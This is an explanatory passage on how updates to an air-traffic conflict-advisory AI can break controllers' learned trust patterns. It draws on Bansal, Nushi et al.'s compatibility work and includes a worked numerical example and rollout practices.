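Controllers learn over time where a system fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) first set out this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their experiments, people learned when to trust an AI and when to override it. An update that made the AI more accurate could still worsen the team's results if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it.

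Suppose 800 of every 1,000 conflicts involve two aircraft and 200 involve three. The old version of the system gets every two-aircraft conflict right but often fails with three. Controllers have learned this, so they accept its advice for two aircraft and solve the three-aircraft conflicts themselves, getting 180 of the 200 right.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, two aircraft | 800 of 800 | 770 of 800 |
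| AI right, three aircraft | 140 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| AI alone | 94% | 96% |
| Controllers with their old habits | 98% | 95% |

The new version makes a third fewer errors, but 30 of them are in conflicts that controllers no longer check. The controllers and the AI together now do worse than before, and worse than the AI alone. If the controllers also learn to follow the new version in conflicts between three aircraft, they will reach 96%. To get back to 98%, they would also have to catch 20 of the 30 new errors without overriding any more good advice. That may be hard, because the new errors are rare and the old version gave them no reason to look for any.

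Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Developers can improve compatibility by penalizing the new version during training for errors the old version didn't make. A higher penalty preserves more of what operators have learned about the system, but it can make the new version less accurate overall.

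Before an update goes into service, the developer should therefore run both versions on the same recorded conflicts and list every case that only the old version gets right. In the example, overall accuracy shows a gain of 20 cases, while the list shows 30 new errors, all in two-aircraft conflicts. If those errors have something in common, such as an aircraft that is still climbing, the display can warn of it and instructors can include it in a simulator session.

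Controllers who know the old version should then test the new one in the simulator, because newcomers would not have the habits that cause the problem. If the results are good, the organization can introduce the update in a few sectors at a time and keep the old version ready. Controllers need to know when the change will happen and see examples of what is different. Reviewers should check more accepted advisories for the first few weeks.

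Grouping small changes into one or two updates a year gives operators time to learn how each version behaves. But it also leaves known errors in service for longer, so the developer should not wait for the next scheduled update to deal with an error that could bring two aircraft too close together. The developer can correct it at once, or switch off advisories for that kind of conflict until the correction is ready.
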